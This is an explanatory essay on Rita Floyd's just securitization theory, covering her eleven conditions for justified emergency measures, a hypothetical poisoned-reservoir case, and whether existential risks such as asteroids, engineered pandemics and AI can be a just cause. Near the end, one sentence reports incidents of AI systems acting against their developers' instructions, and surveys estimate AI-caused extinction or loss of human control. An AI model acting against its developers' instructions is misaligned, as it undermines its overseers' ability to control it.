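# Just securitization theory and existential risk: which emergency measures could be justified

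## What does it mean to treat something as a security emergency?

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival and answering it with emergency measures that would be unacceptable in ordinary times, such as confining people to their homes or reading their private messages. Just securitization theory sets out when a government or other actor is morally justified in doing this. Rita Floyd, in *The Morality of Security* (2019), modelled it on just war theory, which concerns when states may go to war and how they may fight.

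Existential risks are risks of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly cited examples are pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence, climate change and nuclear war. People worried about these risks sometimes propose measures well outside normal policy, such as sweeping surveillance or compulsory halts to research. Floyd's theory can help assess whether such measures would be morally permissible, although her book opens with a much smaller case, the murder of one soldier on a London street.

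### The Copenhagen School

The idea of securitization comes from scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, usually known as the Copenhagen School. Ole Wæver first published it in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), and Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed it in *Security* (1998) into a method for distinguishing securitization from ordinary politics. They were writing during a dispute between traditional scholars, who studied security as a military matter, chiefly the defence of the state, and a newer generation who wanted to include the environment, the economy, poverty and human rights. The 1998 book covers the wider range of topics but keeps the traditional focus on survival, so an issue counts as a security issue when someone presents it as a matter of survival.

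According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a securitizing actor, usually a person or body with authority such as a minister or a government, declares that something, called the referent object, faces a threat to its existence. The referent object may be a state, an industry, a nation, a religious community, an ecosystem or the planet's climate. The actor claims that the danger is immediate and that normal procedures cannot deal with it. If an audience accepts this claim, the actor has permission to break rules that would otherwise bind it. The audience may be the general public or only a political or military elite. Until the audience accepts the claim, there is only a "securitizing move", which may fail.

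President François Hollande's speech after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 combines the parts of a securitization, and E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory* analyzes it line by line. Hollande was the actor, and the French people and their liberty were the referent object. He described the Islamic State group as a danger to the whole world, said it had to be destroyed, and announced border controls and a state of emergency, which gave the security forces controversial new powers at home. The chapter counts this as a successful securitization.

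The scheme draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that some utterances do things as well as describe them, such as saying "I do" at a wedding or naming a ship. Wæver treated "security" as an utterance of this type. By applying the word to a development, a state's representative claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. So the size of a danger does not determine whether it becomes a security issue. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments accept traffic deaths as a fact of life and have suspended civil rights and waged wars over terrorism.

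The school can still accept that threats are real, and Floyd notes that Wæver grants that many are. Wæver and his colleagues decline to "peek behind" a claim to check whether the threat is real because they think they learn more by studying how people construct threats, and partly because of a moral conviction about how the language of security affects politics.

In the 1998 scheme, an issue can be non-political, political or securitized. Neither officials nor the public take much interest in a non-political issue. Governments make decisions about a political issue, spend money on it and face open argument over both. A securitized issue escapes these constraints of ordinary politics. Issues can move in either direction, and returning a securitized issue to ordinary politics is called desecuritization. Floyd's test for politicization is slightly stricter. In *When Is Securitization Morally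 Required?*, a chapter of her later book *The Duty to Secure*, an issue is politicized only when someone has put concrete, ordinary measures in place, and parliamentary debate is not enough. Road safety is politicized in this sense because it is governed by speed limits, seat-belt laws and vehicle inspections, which can be enforced without emergency powers.

### Declaring a threat and acting on it

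A politician can call something a security threat and then do nothing unusual about it. Wæver mentions James Baker, US Secretary of State under the first President Bush, who described environmental problems as threats to the security of American citizens. No state of emergency followed, and environmental policy stayed with the usual agencies, budgets and treaties. In March 2020, by contrast, British ministers declared Covid-19 a danger to life and also ordered the population to stay at home.

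In E-IR's *Interview*, Floyd distinguishes "rhetorical" from "full" securitization. A rhetorical securitization consists of a declared threat and the audience's consent, which is mostly tacit. In a full securitization, the actor, or someone under the actor's power, also changes their behaviour in a relevant way. Floyd's example is states' responses to Covid-19.

The Copenhagen School never quite decided whether securitization requires emergency measures. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, collected the conflicting passages from the 1998 book. One lists emergency action and rule-breaking among the components of securitization. In another, explicitly, nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, as long as somebody has argued that the threat exists. In a third, success depends on the audience. Floyd's most charitable reading is that an issue counts as securitized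 once the audience accepts the threat, but that the securitization "succeeds" only when extraordinary measures follow.

Floyd's own position is awkward, as she admits. In the 2016 article she argued that scholars should not impose a threshold, and that a measure counts as security whenever officials change what they do and justify the change by the threat they declared, however routine the measure. When she writes about ethics, she does impose a threshold and counts only exceptional measures. In the interview she calls this "a sort of disordered position". For the moral question, the narrower definition seems right. A speech about danger can mislead or frighten people, but the need for a special justification becomes pressing when the state starts to detain them, watch them or close their businesses. Just securitization theory therefore includes exceptional measures in its definition of securitization.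 In *Symposium introduction*, a short summary of the theory, Floyd describes them as measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence they involve or risk.

An extraordinary measure need not be illegal. The 2016 article lists three forms that the exception takes in liberal democracies:

- The legislature passes new laws to govern the crisis.
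- The government receives emergency powers that are permissible only because of the threat.
- The state turns its existing security apparatus, or existing emergency legislation, on a problem it has not handled that way before.

Most modern emergencies look like this, and few involve a ruler who sets the law aside. For autocracies and non-state groups, Floyd relies instead on what most reasonable persons would call exceptional, a test she concedes is rather equivocal.

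### Why scholars distrust emergencies, and why some want security anyway

Floyd's book begins with the murder of Lee Rigby, an off-duty soldier whom two men killed in south-east London on 22 May 2013. The security services had known of both men for years and were criticised for not stopping them. Two weeks later, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the American National Security Agency, and the extent of state surveillance caused an outcry. Much of the public wanted the state to treat terrorism as an emergency but disliked what that involved.

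Floyd thinks the suspicion is sensible. Emergency politics can systematically infringe rights, widen police powers, alienate whole groups who fall under suspicion, and lead to lethal force. It also takes decisions away from democratic debate, and it can harm bystanders. Floyd quotes the criminologist Lucia Zedner, who compares security to a fire engine that may run people over as it rushes to a fire. In 2005, for example, armed police in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician on his way to work, after mistaking him for a terrorist.

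Wæver worried that if something becomes a security problem when elites declare it one, elites can use the declaration to keep control, and he saw no easy way to prevent this. His main case was communist Eastern Europe, where regimes regarded almost all social contact with the West as potentially destabilizing and could justify acting against people who pressed for change by claiming that the state's survival was at stake. In his reading, Western détente helped by reducing the threats to those regimes, which left them fewer excuses for such action. He summed up his conclusion in the slogan "less security, more politics!" and applied it to the environment too, because the word "security" suggests a state defending itself against a hostile will, while environmental damage is generally unintentional.

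Other scholars start from the condition of being secure, which they value highly. Ken Booth, quoted in an E-IR essay on insecurity, defines security as "survival plus", where the plus is enough freedom from life-determining threats to leave a person room for choice. He thus equates security with emancipation. But Floyd remarks that people who value the condition of security often reject forcible means of reaching it, so Booth's view does not imply support for emergency powers. Some writers on climate challenge Wæver more directly, arguing that the crisis is so grave that governments ought to securitize it and mobilize accordingly. Floyd sees pandemics and climate change as the cases that are shifting opinion. Scholars who came to distrust securitization because of how it was applied to immigration are now alarmed by a danger that they believe is real and that ordinary politics has not contained.

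The critical literature on securitization offers little guidance on whether an emergency response is justified. Ian Loader, a criminologist who responded to Floyd's book in a symposium, compares this literature with research on "moral panics", the waves of public alarm over crime or deviance. In both fields, analysts trace who spread the fear and who suffered from the response, usually with evident disapproval, and imply that the response was out of proportion. They seldom ask whether the alarm was warranted or what a proportionate response would have been. Without answers to those questions, they cannot support their criticism.

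Floyd wrote her theory to fill this gap. It seemed reasonable to her that emergency measures are at least sometimes permissible, for example against a pervasive and highly lethal infectious disease, but her discipline had no systematic way to identify the justifiable cases. To supply one, she had to break with the Copenhagen School on a central point, because judging whether a securitization is justified requires asking whether the threat is real. She still wants fewer and less destructive securitizations, and allows that no real-world example may meet her conditions. Loader is sympathetic but doubts that officials will listen. People in the middle of an emergency often deny that they are securitizing anything, and they will say they don't have time to weigh evidence against a list of principles.

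### What the theory borrows from just war

Just war theory developed within Christian thought, and secular philosophers and lawyers later adopted it. *Jus ad bellum* governs the decision to go to war, which requires a just cause (such as defence against attack), right intention, legitimate authority, a reasonable chance of success, a proportionate balance of good over harm, and that war be a last resort. *Jus in bello* governs the fighting. Soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, use no more force than necessary, and avoid harm out of proportion to the military gain. Many recent authors add *jus post bellum*, which covers the parties' obligations after the war. On the traditional view, the first two sets of rules are independent, so an army can fight justly in a war its government was wrong to start.

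Floyd borrows from the just war tradition for two main reasons. First, war and securitization both involve extraordinary measures that leaders can misuse, and the tradition contains centuries of argument about how to restrain such measures. Second, it has had some practical effect, for instance in the public debate over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Critics reply that the tradition makes war look like an ethical choice. Floyd concedes that politicians have abused it but insists that its historical aim was to limit war. The analogy between war and securitization is inexact, since war necessarily involves killing and securitization only occasionally does. A threat in Floyd's theory also does not need an enemy behind it, so a flood or a virus can qualify.

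### Two senses of "existential"

People who study the long-term future use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction, or of another outcome that would permanently deprive humanity of most of what it might have achieved. Examples of the latter are a worldwide tyranny that never ended and a collapse from which civilization never recovered. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that covers very serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. Authors set the threshold at different levels, from around ten million deaths to a tenth of the world's population. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, so it was a global catastrophe by the lower standard, but it did not destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

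Floyd's theory requires an objective existential threat, which is a danger likely enough to destroy a referent object or its essential character. The referent object can be a political or social order, an ecosystem, a non-human species, or individual people, so the threat need not endanger humanity as a whole. For individuals, Floyd counts dangers to survival and to the basic needs that people must meet to live minimally decent lives.

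In Floyd's theory, a severe outbreak in a single city of dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease, can be an existential threat if the evidence shows that many residents are likely to die. The outbreak endangers the survival of those residents, but it is not an existential risk to humanity, and it need not be a global catastrophic risk either. Scholars do not use these terms consistently. In *Existential security*, a proposal for security policy centred on human survival, Nathan Sears (2020) uses "existential threats" for man-made dangers that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction, a definition that excludes the dengue outbreak.

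Conversely, an existential risk may not be an objective existential threat, because Floyd's definition of a threat includes a condition about probability and the definition of an existential risk does not. A very large asteroid could end the human species, so the chance of one hitting Earth next year is an existential risk, however small. But an impact next year is far too unlikely to be an objective existential threat.

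## What conditions must emergency measures meet?

Floyd's theory has eleven conditions, and the improbable asteroid fails the first. Five govern the decision to begin emergency measures, three govern how officials carry them out, and three cover when and how they must end them. An actor who meets the five starting conditions may securitize but need not. Securitization becomes a duty only when ordinary measures have also failed.

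### The threat must be real

The just reason condition requires an objective existential threat. In the chapter *Just Initiation of Securitization*, Floyd (2019) argues that nothing less is enough, because emergency measures break important rules and only a real danger can justify that. Invented threats and sincere panics that the evidence doesn't support therefore don't meet the condition. Neither does a wave of car thefts, even if it angers voters, because it threatens neither anyone's survival nor the essential character of society.

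Floyd uses "objective" in an evidence-relative sense, which does not require certainty. *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* takes up the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between judgements that presuppose all the relevant facts and judgements that rest on the available evidence. People learn all the facts only in hindsight, if ever, so a rule that required them would allow action only after the disaster. Governments already act on forecasts, for example when they use population forecasts to plan infrastructure years ahead. Actors must still gather evidence that comes close to the facts, and Floyd holds them culpable if they don't. A minister who orders a quarantine on the basis of careful tests has a just reason even if the tests later prove wrong, but a minister who never asked for tests does not have that excuse.

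An existential threat need not be deadly. Floyd counts an infection as one if it disables people so severely, in body or mind, that they can no longer live as human beings should. A threat can also reach people indirectly, as when a lake turns toxic and the communities that live off it starve. A liberal democracy faces an existential threat when a hostile neighbour is about to annex it. The same is true when a domestic movement is about to turn it into a dictatorship, even though its territory and population would remain.

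Floyd sorts threats by origin into three groups:

- **Agent-intended threats**, which one agent deliberately directs at another, such as terrorism or a cyber-attack.
- **Agent-caused threats**, which follow from people's behaviour although nobody intends them. Sometimes people do not realize that their combined actions endanger others, which Floyd calls obliviousness. In other cases, which she calls harmful neglect, they fail to guard against harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen.
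- **Agent-lacking threats**, which have no human source, such as a mosquito-borne disease.

Floyd (2019), in *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, mentions climate change as a threat that people cause unintentionally, and an asteroid on course for Earth as one with a natural source. Both kinds of threat can supply a just reason, as can threats that people pose deliberately. But the origin affects what evidence an actor needs, since astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while assessing a terrorist threat requires some idea of what the terrorists want.

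A single danger can have several origins. In the 2022 symposium by Floyd, Loader and colleagues, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale applies the theory to white supremacy in the United States. She counts police officers who use excessive force against African Americans as an intended threat. She counts prosecutors and judges as a caused threat when their decisions add to the danger without any aim to harm. Unequal health care makes a natural threat such as Covid-19 more deadly. In her view, the combined effect on people's ability to live minimally decent lives is an objective existential threat.

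### The thing under threat must deserve protection

The threat must be real, and the thing under threat, called the referent object, must also deserve emergency protection. Floyd calls this second condition just referent. She assesses a referent object by what it does for basic human needs, which she takes to be physical health and autonomy. Human beings qualify because they are valuable in themselves. Everything else has value only through its contribution to people's needs. A political or social order must meet the needs of the people inside it to a minimum level and respect the needs of outsiders. An ecosystem or a species must contribute to the needs of a sufficiently large group of people, so a snail on which nobody depends would not qualify, however close it was to extinction.

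Floyd concludes that only democratic states can be just referent objects, because autonomy is a basic need and only democracies protect it. The communist regimes that worried Wæver therefore could not have justified emergency powers by pointing to their own survival, even when it was in real danger. Their citizens, as human beings, would still have been just referent objects, for example when an epidemic threatened them.

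Without the basic-needs test, any regime with real enemies would have a just cause, including one that starved or enslaved its own population. Floyd also uses the test in place of the public consent that other theorists require. Loader was surprised to find no condition about whether the audience accepts the emergency, and he reports Floyd's view that the basic-needs test serves the same purpose. But a democracy that meets its people's needs could pass the test and still declare an emergency that most of them oppose.

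Floyd makes one exception for individuals. People she calls "morally wicked" have made themselves targets for defensive emergency action and lose the entitlement to defend themselves. The remaining conditions still apply to measures against them, because she does not want the theory to permit revenge.

### Why just cause comes first

Just reason and just referent together make up just cause. Following the just war scholar Jeff McMahan, Floyd treats just cause as the most important condition, because an actor without one cannot satisfy any of the others, even in principle.

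These conditions depend on just cause because of how she defines them. Right intention is the aim of achieving the just cause, so an actor without a just cause cannot have it. Macro-proportionality counts only the good named in the just cause, so without a just cause there is no good to outweigh any harm. Chance of success is the chance of achieving the just cause. Suppose a government locks down a province because a badly run laboratory has reported an epidemic that does not exist, and a second test would have exposed the mistake. The lockdown is impermissible even if the ministers are sincere, the police are polite, and the empty roads save some lives.

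However, a just cause is not enough to justify emergency measures, because a government that faces a real threat to its people can still fail any of the remaining conditions.

### Sincere aims, and more good than harm

Rulers have often used real dangers as a pretext for serving their own interests. During the Covid-19 pandemic, critics accused illiberal governments of declaring emergencies mainly to legitimize themselves or extend their control over society. The requirement of right intention excludes this, because the actor must sincerely aim to protect the referent object it has named. Floyd wants to prevent what she calls agent-benefiting securitization, in which the main beneficiary is the actor who declared the threat. This seems to allow a government to gain popularity as a side effect of protecting its people. As in just war theory, motives are hard to prove, and outsiders usually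 have to infer them from conduct. For example, a ban on public gatherings that covers the opposition's rallies but not the ruling party's would be strong evidence of a self-serving motive.

Macro-proportionality requires the expected good of the whole emergency to exceed its expected harm. Floyd restricts which benefits count as good. If police searches for a bomb also turn up stolen cars, the recovered cars do not help to justify the searches. Without this restriction, a government could use an emergency to pursue popular goals that would never justify one by themselves. Floyd states no similar restriction on harm, so damage to the economy or to particular groups also counts. Some critics of pandemic lockdowns objected to them because of such damage.

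Floyd adds that not every just cause is weighty enough to permit securitization. When the referent object is something other than people, its loss must also undermine human well-being so severely that people themselves face an existential threat. Emergency measures to protect a wetland or a constitution are therefore harder to justify than the definition of an objective existential threat alone would suggest. Wolfendale expects non-state groups to pass this condition more easily than states, because a state can restrict the freedom of millions and deploy an army, while a protest movement has mostly civil disobedience and sabotage available.

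### Better odds than the alternatives

Under Floyd's chance-of-success condition, securitization is permissible only if it is judged more likely to achieve the just cause than less harmful options. These are politicization, which means handling the issue through ordinary policy, and deliberate inaction, such as deciding not to respond to a terrorist attack. Floyd sees this condition as an application of the ethics of self-defence, in which people may use force when the evidence available to them suggests it is the best option.

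The standard is relative, so measures with a poor chance of success can meet it. If emergency measures have a one-in-ten chance of stopping an epidemic and ordinary health policy has a one-in-fifty chance, the emergency measures meet the standard. If they had a 60 per cent chance and ordinary policy had a 70 per cent chance, they would fail it, even though they would be far more likely to work than in the first case. A low chance of success does count against a measure under macro-proportionality, because it reduces the expected good. A one-in-ten chance of saving 5,000 people has an expected value of 500 lives, so a measure likely to cause 600 deaths would not be proportionate.

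Wolfendale objects to the success condition. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, enslaved people rose up several times with no reasonable hope of winning, and people now regard them as heroes. Wolfendale reads Floyd's theory as condemning these uprisings. She suggests weakening or dropping the condition for groups that resist an oppressive state, since otherwise the powerless would be allowed to use only ordinary means that have already failed them.

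Floyd replied that Wolfendale had mistaken a comparative standard for an absolute one. An uprising that will probably fail can still meet it if its prospects are better than those of petitions or inaction. This reply works when success is unlikely but not when it is impossible, because if rebellion and petition are both certain to fail, neither has the greater chance. For hopeless cases, Floyd turns to the philosopher Daniel Statman, who argues that success depends on the goal of a defensive act, so people who rise against an overwhelming aggressor at least succeed in reaffirming their honour. Wolfendale had already considered counting the assertion of human dignity as success, but rejected the idea because nobody would know how to measure the chance of achieving it. Her doubt seems right. Moreover, the good named in the just cause is protection from the threat, so if reaffirming honour counted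 as success, the condition would no longer measure what Floyd designed it to measure.

The five conditions omit legitimate authority and last resort, both prominent in just war theory. Floyd leaves out legitimate authority because she wants the theory to cover actors other than states, and she moves last resort to her account of when securitization is a duty.

### Three limits on conduct

Police officers, health inspectors and soldiers can carry out emergency measures unjustly even when their government was right to adopt them. In *Just Conduct in Securitization*, Floyd (2019) sets three rules for these people, whom she calls executors.

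Emergency measures must be appropriate and must aim only at the threat that justified the emergency. A measure that exceeds the threat or pursues some other problem has no just cause. If a health ministry collects data on people's movements to trace an infection, the police may not use it to look for burglars. Without this rule, a government could use one real danger to justify anything else it wanted to do.

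The type of threat also limits how much force executors may use, since Floyd considers a lethal response to a non-lethal threat unjust. Because she counts some non-lethal dangers as existential, a government can have just cause for emergency measures even when nobody may use deadly force. For example, soldiers guarding a quarantine against a severely disabling but non-fatal disease could not justly shoot people who try to leave.

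Executors must also choose the least harmful of the measures that they judge effective. If isolation at home would stop an infection as well as detention in camps, the camps are impermissible, and if neither would stop it, both are impermissible. The measures must also do less harm to the referent object than it would suffer if the government abandoned the emergency, which rules out a cordon that starves the city it is meant to protect. Macro-proportionality also compares harms, but it applies to the emergency as a whole, so a government can meet that condition and still choose a needlessly brutal measure.

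Finally, executors must respect a limited number of human rights, including the right to life and freedom from torture and arbitrary detention. Floyd keeps the list short because emergency measures almost always restrict some rights, such as privacy or freedom of movement, so a duty to respect every right would forbid nearly all of them. She thinks a theory meant to guide action cannot be unreasonably demanding. Even the listed rights do not appear to be absolute. The chapter considers possible moral exemptions from the rules of conduct, and in the book she says that torture is sometimes permissible. This weakens the rule considerably, because governments are most likely to claim an exemption in the emergencies where prisoners most need protection.

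The names of these rules changed between the book and the 2022 symposium. The book's table of contents, as reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, has plain headings for the first two rules, and Floyd uses similar wording in her interview with E-IR. Her symposium summary uses just war terms.

| What executors must do | 2019 book | 2022 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Aim measures only at the threat | Targeted security measures | Proportionality |
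| Use the least harmful effective measures | Least harmful option | Necessity |
| Respect certain human rights | A restraint on executors' conduct | Discrimination |

The newer labels can mislead. The 2022 summary uses "proportionality" both for this rule of conduct and for the starting condition that weighs good against harm, which the book calls macro-proportionality. Floyd says in a footnote that she chose the names "proportionality" and "necessity" to make the two rules easier to tell apart, and that each rule draws on both of the just war principles with those names. In just war theory, "discrimination" mainly means telling combatants from civilians, while Floyd's rule protects everyone the emergency affects.

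### A poisoned reservoir

A hypothetical case shows how the eight conditions work together. A democratic city of 300,000 people draws its water from one reservoir. Laboratory tests find a deadly poison in the water, hospitals are filling up, and an extremist group announces that it has hidden more canisters in the pipes. Toxicologists expect about 2,000 deaths if the authorities do nothing. With public warnings and extra deliveries of bottled water, about 400 people would still die, because some residents would miss the warnings or run out of clean water.

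The city government wants to go further for ten days by shutting off the mains, seizing all the bottled water in shops and warehouses to ration it, and letting the police search any building on the water network without a warrant. It expects these measures to reduce deaths from the poison to about 50, but to cause about ten other deaths because fires will be harder to put out and medical care will be interrupted.

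1. **Just reason.** The tests and the hospital admissions are good evidence of a lethal threat, and the threat is agent-intended. If it later turned out that the poison had been breaking down harmlessly, the government would still have had a just reason.
2. **Just referent.** The residents are human beings, so they qualify without further argument. The water system matters because they depend on it.
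3. **Right intention.** The mayor wants to keep people alive and is not looking for an excuse to search her opponents' offices.
4. **Macro-proportionality.** The emergency would save about 1,950 people compared with doing nothing and about 350 compared with warnings alone. Either figure outweighs ten deaths, the shopkeepers' losses and the intrusion into people's homes.
5. **Chance of success.** The measures would protect residents better than warnings or inaction.
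6. **Targeted measures.** The police look for canisters, and they do not use what they find to pursue unpaid taxes or expired visas.
7. **Least harmful option.** Engineers work out which pipes could carry poison to the taps, and the police search only the buildings on those pipes. Tankers supply the hospitals, so the shut-off does not harm patients more than the poison would have.
8. **Human rights.** The police do not torture a captured member of the group to find the remaining canisters, and they do not round up people who merely share the group's religion. The threat is lethal, so an officer could shoot someone about to empty another canister into the supply if nothing gentler would stop them. An officer could not shoot a shopkeeper for hiding bottled water.

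On these facts the government may go ahead. Now suppose that a neighbouring city offers to connect its own clean supply within two hours, under an ordinary contract, and that engineers can seal off the contaminated pipes completely. The engineers expect about 50 deaths under this plan too. The poison is still as deadly and the mayor still as sincere, but the seizures and searches no longer offer a better chance of protecting residents than a less harmful alternative. They therefore fail the fifth condition, so the government may not begin them.

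### How high is the bar?

Matt McDonald, an international relations scholar, reviewed Floyd's book for *Ethics & International Affairs* in 2020. He praised her for setting out and defending her own moral standards in a field where scholars more often only challenge other people's. He thought her general refusal to equivocate would "rile plenty" of readers, but that it also produced clear and specific criteria.

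His main complaint was that the book does not deliver the promised "systematic normative theory of security". In his view it is a theory of securitization, and it will offer little to readers who doubt that securitization captures what security means or how it works. Paul Roe, a security scholar who took part in the 2022 symposium, made a related point with the example of a wave of burglaries. The police can arrest the burglars, householders can fit alarms, or the city can open youth centres that give young people the skills to find work. Roe counts all three as security practices, but alarms and youth centres involve little of the harm that Floyd's conditions exist to justify. Floyd accepts that gentler practices need an ethics too, and says she began with the measures that are hardest to justify.

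That narrowness matters little to anyone assessing emergency powers in particular. Another of McDonald's doubts seems more serious. Securitization is a less definite activity than war. It might mean armed force, geoengineering or even development aid, and he wonders how one list of principles can settle what is just across such different practices. The water case was easy partly because someone had already supplied the numbers.

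Floyd deliberately made her conditions strict, and Loader reads her as expecting few real cases, if any, to meet them. By 2022 the pandemic had given Floyd a stronger candidate. She thought the number of excess deaths and the success of lockdowns highlighted the possibility that securitization is sometimes permissible and perhaps even required.

Loader worried that officials would have no time to work through such a list. Floyd answered that emergencies often leave more time for thought than people assume. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first instruction that people with symptoms should stay at home for seven days and the legal start of lockdown. Officials could work through the conditions in that time, but if a city's water supply were poisoned, they might have only a few hours.

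## Can an uncertain and unprecedented catastrophe be a just cause?

Floyd's condition of just reason requires a danger that threatens the referent object "with a sufficiently high probability", and the actor has to judge that probability from evidence. If a reservoir is poisoned, engineers can test the water and doctors can count the patients. There is no evidence this direct for existential risks, because humanity has never gone extinct and some of the proposed causes are new technologies with almost no history.

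### How high is "sufficiently high"?

Floyd attaches no number to the phrase. In *The ethics of securitisation*, a 2021 interview with Mitja Sardoč, she says that scholars still have to work out the thresholds for a just securitization.

A sensible threshold for a "sufficiently high" probability lies somewhere between "more likely than not" and "too probable to ignore", and probably rises with the harshness of the measure. The first reading seems too strict. Hardly any existential risk would qualify, since even researchers who are alarmed usually put the chance of extinction this century well below 50 per cent. Yet a person may surely defend herself against someone who points a revolver at her with one bullet in six chambers. On the second reading, a one-in-a-thousand chance could justify emergency powers, and governments face many dangers of about that size. This is hard to reconcile with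 Floyd's insistence that only real threats can justify breaking important rules. Floyd says in her reply to critics that greater harm needs a higher threshold of justification, though she is comparing kinds of security practice, not probabilities.

The phrase can also hide the difference between how probable a threat is and how good the evidence for that probability is. Astronomers may have excellent evidence that an asteroid has a 1-in-50 chance of hitting Earth, while a committee may think a new technology is very dangerous on flimsy grounds. The astronomers' evidence supports the belief that the chance is 1 in 50, not the belief that the asteroid will hit. So a careful government can meet Floyd's evidence-relative standard and still face a danger that is too improbable to count.

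Timing also matters, because the interview describes the threat in a just cause as "current". An asteroid already on a collision course seems to be a current danger even if the impact is years away, but it is less clear that a pathogen nobody has made is one. Floyd addresses this problem in her 2019 chapter on just reason, where she asks whether pre-emptive securitization against future threats is ever permissible.

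### Evidence without a track record

Insurers estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires. For catastrophes that have never happened, people have to rely on other evidence, which varies widely in quality.

Humanity's survival so far is one piece of evidence about the risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk were *p* each year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 200,000. This is about 10 per cent if *p* is 1 in 87,000, and less than one in a million if *p* is 1 in 14,000. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who made this calculation in 2019, concluded that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. The inference is complicated because nobody would be around to observe an extinction. The calculation also does not cover dangers that people have only recently learned to create.

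Physical measurement can do much better, as it does for asteroids. Models can extend measurements to events that haven't happened yet, for example by estimating deaths from a new virus once doctors know how easily it spreads and how often it kills. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd accepts modelling as evidence in some cases, such as research vaccines. But for a hypothetical virus, the modeller has to guess the inputs.

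Smaller events of the same type can also provide evidence. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. In 1993, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but the strain was harmless. These events are good evidence that laboratories leak and that some people want to kill indiscriminately, but weak evidence about the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. Similarly, incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' instructions are weak evidence about the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

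When other evidence runs out, people ask experts. Expert opinion is useful evidence when it summarizes measurements or experience that others lack, but much less useful when the experts are guessing too.

### An asteroid with a 3 per cent chance

In December 2024, a telescope in Chile found an asteroid about 60 metres across, later named 2024 YR4. The estimated chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1 per cent in late January 2025, and NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February. Within a week it had dropped to about 0.004 per cent.

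The probability rose and then suddenly fell without any error by astronomers. Early observations fix an asteroid's orbit only roughly, so astronomers can say only that it will pass somewhere within a long strip of space at the relevant time. If every point on the strip is equally likely, the chance of impact is Earth's width divided by the strip's length. A chance of 3.1 per cent corresponds to a strip of about 410,000 kilometres, a little more than the distance to the Moon. Each new observation shortens the strip, so the probability rises while Earth remains within it. In most cases, the strip eventually no longer includes Earth, and the probability falls sharply. At 3.1 per cent, the odds were about 31 to 1 that this would happen.

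Two international groups had agreed in advance on what to do at different probabilities of impact. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group starts planning possible space missions at the same probability if the object is larger than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years. The recommended threshold for preparations on the ground is 10 per cent, for objects larger than 20 metres and impacts within 20 years. So the asteroid triggered a warning and came within the range for mission planning, but never reached the threshold for ground preparations.

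All of these steps are ordinary politics, because pointing a telescope or designing a spacecraft doesn't require emergency powers. Floyd's conditions would matter only for drastic measures, such as forcing people out of their homes or setting off a nuclear device in space, which the 1963 test-ban treaty forbids.

Whether 2024 YR4 was ever an objective existential threat depends partly on who was in danger. The asteroid was far too small to endanger humanity, but it could have destroyed a city. It could have hit anywhere along a line about 20,000 kilometres long, from the eastern Pacific to South Asia, and caused damage up to 50 kilometres from the impact. If all points on that line were equally likely, the peak risk to any one city on it was about 1 in 6,500. A mayor who forcibly evacuated her city on that basis would have lacked a just reason, even though her evidence was excellent. She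 would also have failed the chance-of-success condition, since a few more nights of observation were likely to show whether the city was in danger, at almost no cost.

Waiting carried little risk that February, but that could have changed. The asteroid was moving away and would soon be too faint to see until 2028. If the probability of impact had still been 3 per cent when it disappeared from view, governments would have had to decide whether to build a deflection mission before knowing if they needed one. Even then, they could have paid for the mission through an ordinary budget.

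### Estimates for engineered pandemics and AI

The published probabilities for engineered pandemics and AI come from people's judgment rather than physical measurement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own best guesses at the chance of existential catastrophe within a century. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on shorter-range questions, estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade each other. The tournament figures below are medians.

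| Who estimated | What they estimated | Engineered pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | about 3% | 10% |
| Tournament experts | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.38% |

Even after months of argument, the tournament's two groups differed a hundredfold on pathogens and about eightfold on AI.

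Newer work has not closed the gap. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of an eight-week exchange between people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group finished with a median of 20 per cent for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12 per cent. Their estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave about a 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, under a definition broader than extinction, and the worried group about 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was about when the danger would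 arrive, which matters for a theory that requires a current threat.

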